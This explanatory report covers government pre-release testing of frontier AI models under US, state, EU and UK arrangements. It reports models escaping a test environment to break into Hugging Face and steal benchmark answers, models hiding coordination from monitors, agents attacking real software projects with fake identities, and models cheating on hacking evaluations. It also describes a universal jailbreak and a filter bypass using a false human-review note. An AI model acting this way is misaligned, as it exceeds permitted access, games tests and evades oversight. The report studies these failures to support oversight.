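The choice was largely political. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also had a reason to accept several layers of auditing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

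But the design also suits the problem behind the summer's hacking incidents, which had embarrassed three of the signatories. A team inside the company can watch a model throughout its training, whereas government testers see it only when it is nearly finished. CAISI's current budget probably also played a part, since it could not cover inspectors at six companies.

The weak point is the auditor's independence. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and the signatories have not yet agreed on the standards the auditor should apply. A financial auditor also works for the company it examines, but follows published standards and answers to a regulator.

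The Accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. A month later, by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker, because a company only "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January, in White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

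The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees all this. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks. One of the report's three areas is "model control and accountability", which covers the risk that CAISI's mandate omits.

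The task force may also bring the government information that the Accord does not. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. One of its vice chairs is to build a reporting system that would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The tone was stern, but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

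### What the states require

Unlike the federal government, California and New York have passed laws that bind developers of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

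Like Biden's order, both laws make companies provide information. Neither, as enacted, sets up government testing or requires a developer to give the state access to a model. California's law also covers models that developers use internally, which the federal access period does not. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models.

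## How the EU gets access, and whether it can do so before release

Unlike any American agency, the European Commission has a legal right to demand access to an AI model from its developer. But the AI Act regulates products, and a model becomes a product only when a company puts it on the market. The Commission's right is therefore clearest for models that people can already use, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to models that nobody outside the company has.

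### What developers must do themselves

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves most of the testing to developers. Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model (usually one trained with more than 10^25 operations) to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

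Article 55 doesn't specify particular tests or a pass mark, and it doesn't require developers to show the model to anyone. Most large developers rely for the details on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that describes one way to meet the Act's duties. A developer may choose another way, but must then convince the Commission that it is good enough.

### The Code of Practice

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework for handling systemic risks in all its models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the framework must divide risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that no model has reached yet, and estimate when a model will reach that tier. The developer then runs light evaluations during development at points it has set in advance, such as when training reaches a given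 amount of compute.

The developer carries out the full assessment before launch. It identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its testers missed some of what the model can do. It may launch the model only if the risks are acceptable, but it sets the criteria itself and judges whether they are met.

The AI Office learns about this from a model report, which covers the assessment of one particular model. The developer must provide it by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report at launch and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Suppose that a company realises on 1 March 2027 that its next training run will pass the EU threshold, and that it launches the model on 1 September:

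| Latest date | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Notification to the Commission |
| 12 April | A finished safety framework |
| 19 April | An unredacted copy of the framework for the AI Office |
| 1 September (launch) | The model report, or an interim version |
| 22 September | The full report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one |

The AI Office would know about this model five and a half months before its public release, which is plenty of time to ask questions. But none of these deadlines gives the Office access to the model, and the full test results could arrive three weeks after launch.

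The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. A developer can go without them if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Any reports from outside evaluators go to the AI Office with the model report, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Office therefore gets some evidence that the developer did not produce, although the developer chose the evaluators.

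Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models, including ones with very few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. These terms are generous, but they apply to models already on the market.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Christoph. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is the most prominent company to refuse (Digital Watch, *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*). It argued in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

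### Dialogue, requests and access to the model

The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since August 2025, a year before it could compel them to answer. It calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It expected to hold more of them after its powers began. The dialogues can cover an unreleased model if the developer is willing to discuss one.

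If talks with the developer aren't enough, the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission formally request the documents that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

Article 92 lets officials test the model themselves. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may do this on either of two grounds. It may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that earlier answers were insufficient. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the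 member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, gives a much longer list, including the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during testing. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can specify how fast the model must respond, so that a developer can't comply by supplying a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also make the developer stop logging the testers' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential.

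These terms go further than any access that NIST has announced for CAISI, and the Commission can set a deadline and fine a company that misses it. The regulation also protects the developer. Outside experts must keep its secrets and declare their interests, and the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but only because the expert is not independent or fails another legal criterion.

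### Whether the law covers a model before release

Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to using these powers before release. It excludes from the Act any research, testing or development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that this creates a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before market entry.

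The Commission reads the law differently. Its officials told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a developer's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this reading some support, since it requires developers to address risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. A completely literal exemption would also be odd, because adversarial testing before launch is itself a testing activity, and the exemption would put it outside the scope of the Act that requires it.

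Defenders of the exemption can reasonably argue that a duty beginning on launch day could still force a developer to test earlier, because launching without any results would break the law that day. The developer would not breach the duty if it never launched the model.

But this reply doesn't explain why developers have to notify the Commission about a model that may not be in training yet. The notification would have little purpose if the Act did not apply to the model until launch. The Commission's reading therefore seems better for a model on its way to the European market. It is much weaker for a model that the company will never sell, because the Act's duties fall on "providers", defined as those who place a model on the market or put a system into service.

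The AI Office may not be able to demand a model before release, even if the developer's duties start by then. Article 92 seems to allow it, because it refers to models with systemic risk without requiring them to be on the market. The exemption for research, testing and development activities arguably does not cover an official evaluation. The implementing regulation also points towards access before release. It lets the Commission prevent a model from being made available on the market in urgent cases with an apparent infringement, and this power would be most useful before launch. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not yet agreed on what the AI Office may do with a model that its developer is still testing.

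To test the model in the example before 1 September, the AI Office would have to consult the Board, decide what access it needs, set a deadline, find experts if its own staff were too few, and run the tests. It could do this in five and a half months if it started promptly, but not if the model report arrived on launch day. Articles 55, 91 and 92 do not require a developer to delay release until the AI Office has finished.

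### The Hugging Face break-in

A real case tested these arguments less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype, which the company called a "pre-release" model and later said was never intended for the public.

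OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the models could only install software packages through an intermediary server. They broke into that server through a previously unknown flaw, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, broke in using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database.

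Küsters recounts further details that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Several copies of the models had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, where they posted working attacks for each other. OpenAI wiped the board and fixed the flaws that allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system built to catch this kind of behaviour apparently missed it, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later.

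It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the prototype. If the Act covers only models that a company places on the market, a prototype that will never be sold falls outside it, however much damage it does. The Commission could respond by citing its own guidelines, which treat all versions from the same main training run as one model. The prototype would then count as a version of a commercial product if the two shared a training run. OpenAI did not say in its incident statement whether they did.

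EU rules seem easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the prototype. OpenAI labeled only the prototype "pre-release", although Küsters treats the model involved as unreleased. If Sol was already on the European market when OpenAI tested it, the exemption for testing "prior to" that point would not obviously cover the test, even though OpenAI ran it internally.

The test probably did not stop being exempt just because the models reached Hugging Face's servers. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for temporary trials of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend to try out its models on Hugging Face.

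Even if the AI Office had won the legal argument, it might have had little power to act on the prototype, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted it and there was nothing to withdraw from sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always reply that it has fixed the problem or moved to another model, and that the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident. One possibility, Pandit said, is to require limits on a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problems.

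As a first step, Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code or new guidance to settle how developers should report serious incidents during tests before market entry. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones. The reporting change would be modest, and it would help even if the AI Office never got access to an unreleased model. The public currently knows about the break-in only because two companies chose to describe it.

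The Commission already treats at least some test incidents as reportable. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public code library. OpenAI did file a report on another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to each other. The Commission would not reveal when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

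The Code's deadlines are also poorly suited to behaviour like the wiki posts. A developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. No deadline clearly applies if a model does something that nobody intended and no measurable harm follows. Outside researchers discovered the posts, so a developer's duty to report would not have helped the AI Office until somebody noticed them.

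### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information, which by 26 August had gone to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Some requests concerned security, access for independent external testers and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

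In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case was the Hugging Face break-in, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. A few days earlier, Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the Commission's requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

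That question is about what happens inside a company before release, so the Commission is acting on its own broad reading of the Act. The disagreement over Article 2(8) may never reach a court if the companies answer in full, but judges would probably have to decide it if one refuses and the Commission fines it. The requests are also a step toward an evaluation, because the AI Office can use Article 92 to check compliance only after the answers to its questions prove insufficient.

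There is no public record that the EU has taken that step, or that it has had access to any model before release, whether by order or by agreement. Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest example. In the spring, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson promised to obtain access "if needed" once the August powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile voluntarily offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described this offer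 as a sign of uncomfortable dependence on the companies' goodwill.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, eventually got access to a Mythos model. In September it was testing Claude Mythos 5, a later version, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A limited group of approved organisations already had the model by then. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA's testing was not an AI Office evaluation, because ENISA is a separate agency that does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

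The Commission's new powers took effect about five weeks before the news of access, so they may have helped conclude the talks. But Anthropic granted the access after negotiation, which is also how the United States and Britain had obtained theirs. So far, the EU's legal right to demand a model has not given it earlier access than the United States gets by asking.

### The plan for testing before market entry

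In its action plan of 7 July 2026, the Commission promised to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models in 2027, after a call for proposals. It explained that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The new body would test what models can do and how well their developers' safeguards work, and would warn the Commission early about new risks. Its work must include cybersecurity, and the plan also mentions biology.

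Under the plan, the body's tests would only help developers to comply with the Act and the Code, and would give developers and the AI Office "a European choice" of outside evaluator. The body will not be a "conformity assessment body", the EU's term for an organisation that formally checks products against legal requirements. The Commission will also propose criteria for evaluators under the Code. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that no new legislation accompanies the plan.

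The plan therefore adds testers without changing the right of access. An American developer that has to bring in outside evaluators before launch could hire the European body, but it could also keep using the American or British ones it already knows. The Commission might instead appoint the European body as its independent expert under Article 92. That could create a conflict of interest if developers are also the body's customers, because the Commission has to consider recent contracts with developers when it judges an expert's independence. A body with secure public funding and no fees from developers would avoid the conflict, and the call for proposals would be a good place to require that.

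Two other projects in the plan are due by the end of 2026. A "blueprint" will describe how developers can give European organisations safe access to models with strong hacking abilities, and should encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned trusted-access programmes. If they did, European officials would hear about a model like Mythos before its first partners received it, but the blueprint creates no obligations. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also building a secure platform where public bodies and companies can try out AI for cyber defence. Participants need their own access to a model, and the Commission does not intend the platform for checking compliance with the AI Act.

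Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier companies. The teams could see a model months before any report reached Brussels, although the companies would presumably have to agree to admit them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access is necessary but not enough. Developers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to choose.

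## Running the tests

As far as outsiders know, the European Union has not yet used its power to evaluate an unreleased model, so the best evidence of how governments run these tests comes from the United States and Britain. CAISI and UK AISI work in broadly similar ways. They agree on terms with the developer, receive a version of the model, run it in a secure environment and try to bring out everything it can do. Then they compare the results with those of people and older models, report to the developer, and test again after any fixes.

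### Agreeing the terms

Before the testers get the model, they and the developer agree on which risks to examine, how long the test will last and what either side may publish. These terms affect how much the results can show. When UK AISI attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it used malicious requests provided by OpenAI, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The developer knows best which requests it meant to block, but testers who write their own requests can also find harmful ones it overlooked.

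Testers often get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that lasted less than a week and others that took more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong, but longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

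The developer and the government also both have secrets to protect. The developer can require testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, give them accounts that expire, and log their activity. But a full log would reveal the government's questions, which it may not want the company to see if the test is classified.

### Choosing the version

Testing an early version of a model gives the developer time to act on the findings, but the released model may behave differently because training continues. A developer can get around this by also sharing a later version. According to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) and the final launch candidates.

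A model can change a lot after it is first tested. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and Anthropic also gave that version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model that the partners received.

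Testers need versions of a model with safeguards, which show what an ordinary user could get out of it, as well as the versions without safeguards that developers often supply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio received four versions of GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September 2026: a standard pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse biology requests, and two versions with safeguards.

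A helpful-only version of a model doesn't always score higher than the ordinary one. On one of OpenAI's tests, which asks a model to predict how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On another biology test, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. Testers who get only one version may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

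### How deep the access goes

A developer can open a model to testers by degrees. With each step the testers can find more, and the developer has more to lose:

| Access | What testers gain | What the developer risks or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | A view of what ordinary users would get | Very little |
| Programming interface, safeguards off | Thousands of automated attempts at dangerous tasks | Misuse, if someone steals the testers' login |
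| Visible reasoning | Evidence of why the model failed, refused or broke a rule | Competitors could learn from the reasoning if it leaked |
| Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise measurements | Testers could work out the model's size and parts of its design |
| Further training | Abilities that prompts alone don't bring out | Computing time, and a version that may be more dangerous |
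| Weights and full internal state | The strongest attacks on the safeguards, and a view of the model's inner workings | Theft of the whole model |

Charnock and colleagues call the first three rows "black-box" access, the fourth "grey-box" and the last two "white-box". The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues interpret black-box access with little background information as meeting the Code's standard of "best practice", and grey-box access with substantial information as meeting "the state of the art". They would use white-box access for big jumps in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result. By that standard, many government tests should have white-box access, though the published American and British ones seem mostly to have had less.

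A developer can provide much of this without handing over the weights. Its own servers can return internal data to the testers or run a training job for them.

Testers can learn more about a model when they can see its reasoning. UK AISI could read Astra's unedited reasoning. The model often asked the user for permission before doing something questionable, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated, which testers could not have learned from its actions alone. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had not been able to see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to measure how often Astra recognised a test.

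### Securing the site

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking exercises, which covered seven models. The institute had turned on internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

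The agents used internet access that the institute had given them, so they did not break out of the test environment. Some had faulty instructions that led them to treat a solvable exercise as impossible within the rules, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions. The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged it only on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

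The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These precautions make some tests less realistic, because an agent on a closed network cannot download the tools an attacker would use. For a later test of Astra, UK AISI had other AI models imitate the internet's responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. This is much safer, but the model being tested may notice the imitation.

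An AI agent can learn things from a sealed test environment that the builders did not mean to reveal. In an April experiment listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Testers call the next step elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and further training to bring out a model's full ability. Much of it consists of giving the model more computation. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. The model was still improving at that limit, and UK AISI expects it would have done better with more. A test that stops early for lack of money can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

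Scores can also be too high because models find shortcuts. CAISI reviewed transcripts of models working on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up answers online in three cases and o3 in one. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Models may also remember published software flaws from their training. On the ExploitBench benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that OpenAI had assigned, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI thinks Astra's overall score of 100% may be inflated.

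Testers deal with this by reading transcripts and writing private tasks. Both take time, but they can change the result. On its own private software-engineering test, CAISI found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A score means little without something to compare it with. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and 12 other experts answer them. The 80th-percentile expert got 36.4% right, and Astra got 48.4%. Testers can also run older models on the same tasks, which costs much less and shows what a release would add to what people can already use. They have to turn off the older models' safeguards too, or the new model may look more capable only because it refuses less.

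### Reporting, fixing and a month's calendar

Testers tell the developer about a serious flaw as soon as they have confirmed it. The developer can often repair its safeguards within days. Removing a dangerous ability from a trained model is much harder, so developers usually strengthen the safeguards or limit who gets the model instead. Hacking tests also reveal unknown flaws in other companies' software. Irregular, a private security lab, found some in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases while testing Astra, and is reporting them to the makers.

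The US framework reportedly allows up to 30 days for a review, but the government hasn't published its procedure. This calendar is an invented example of how testers could use the time:

| Days | Testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Agree the terms and check the test site | Prepares versions with and without safeguards |
| 1–3 | Check access and run familiar tasks | Fixes connection problems |
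| 4–8 | Run automated tests in every domain | Answers technical questions |
| 9–16 | Spend large budgets on the hardest tasks, have experts grade answers and attack the safeguards | Receives urgent findings at once |
| 17 | Deliver the first full findings | Plans repairs |
| 18–23 | Read transcripts and repeat doubtful tests | Repairs the safeguards |
| 24–28 | Attack the repaired safeguards and repeat a sample of the other tests | Supplies the launch version |
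| 29–30 | Write the report and delete their copies | Closes the accounts |

A month is enough for most of the work, but leaves only five days to test the repaired model. A test shorter than a week would end during the automated runs, before anyone had seriously attacked the safeguards. The US reportedly prefers to test nearly finished models, which leaves even less time for large repairs.

### Testing for hacking

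Governments have published more about hacking tests than about any other kind. The simplest are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Each exercise tests a particular skill, so testers also build "cyber ranges", simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's main range has about 20 machines on four connected networks. Exploit benchmarks test a narrower skill by giving the model a known flaw and measuring how far it gets towards a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the benchmark gives partial credit for steps such as triggering a crash and full credit for running the attacker's own code.

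The two institutes published these results in 2026:

| Model | Tester | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Before any general release | 73% of expert exercises; full network takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | On an early version | 71.4% of expert exercises; full takeover in 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | After release | About eight months behind the frontier across several subjects |
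| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | After release | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on ranges |

UK AISI's earlier score of 73% for Mythos Preview is not directly comparable with its score for GPT-5.5, probably because the institute changed the set of exercises between the tests. When it tested GPT-5.5, it scored Mythos Preview at 68.6% and GPT-5.4 at 52.4%, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. On these newer figures, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, though by too little to matter much, and both are far ahead of GPT-5.4.

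Average progress on the range is more informative than the number of complete takeovers. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both got stuck in the office computers before they reached the industrial equipment, so their failures revealed little about whether they could attack a factory or power plant. The later version of Mythos Preview completed this range too.

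UK AISI is running out of tests that are hard enough. It estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November estimate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the faster trend. The institute plans ranges with active defenders, which would be harder and more like a real company's network.

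CAISI combines results from many tests on a single scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and would solve about 91%. CAISI can use these comparisons to check developers' claims about their models. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI estimated that the Pro version was about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

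Both CAISI assessments described here concern Chinese models that anyone could already use. CAISI has also tested unreleased models, but little of what it found is public. British results are therefore the main public evidence of what government testers learn before a release.

### Testing for biological and chemical risks

Testers cannot safely ask a model to help make a weapon and then check whether the weapon works, so they use substitutes. They may ask difficult questions about laboratory work and have experts grade the answers, or use harmless tasks that need some of the same skills.

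Practical questions reveal more than textbook ones, because someone with written instructions can still fail in the lab. SecureBio found that Astra scored 57.8% on VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge. This was the highest score SecureBio had recorded. On another SecureBio test, about human pathogens, Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed with CAISI to help agencies judge the chemical risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

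Testing agents requires checking their actions as well as their answers. SecureBio asked Astra to rebuild specialised biological AI models from the papers describing them. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% on the same tasks. UK AISI published a study of the same ability in October because governments and developers hope to control some biological tools by limiting who can download them. Those limits are much less effective if an agent can rebuild a tool from its paper.

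Laboratory-uplift studies come closest to measuring the real risk. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same safe laboratory task. One group can use the AI model, and the other can use only ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference in success is the uplift. These studies are expensive, and recruiting people and running them usually takes much longer than a month, so a government would have to run most of them on an earlier model and use quicker tests to judge how much the new one has improved.

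### Testing for autonomy and loss of control

Autonomy tests assess whether a model can act without its operators' control and whether it would. UK AISI has built benchmarks for the first question, including RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can break out of a secure environment.

Testers find out what a model would do by putting it in a realistic situation where breaking the rules would help it finish its task. UK AISI based its test of Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, as had happened on its own systems in July. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access that seemed accidental. Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention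 the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The actions included writing harmful code for other people's software and inventing identities to deceive developers.

UK AISI did this work before release, and OpenAI included the results in Astra's system card. The institute later reported that Astra attacked outside software in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can be true because OpenAI's tests covered many more kinds of behaviour. Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but 2 in 500 is still a worrying rate for a model that millions of people may use as an agent. How well these figures reflect real use depends partly on whether Astra detected that it was in a simulation.

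UK AISI also tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research at a simulated AI company. It found no case of Astra doing so. In 2025 it ran alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

### Attacking the safeguards

After a test, a developer can improve a model's safeguards more easily than any other part of it. Testers look mainly for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. UK AISI's experts developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

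Other government findings also led companies to fix flaws. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI attacked Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content, both before and after release. Adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filter entirely. Anthropic fixed this, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI also found a way past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with instructions that hijacked the AI agent, and it worked about half the time. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

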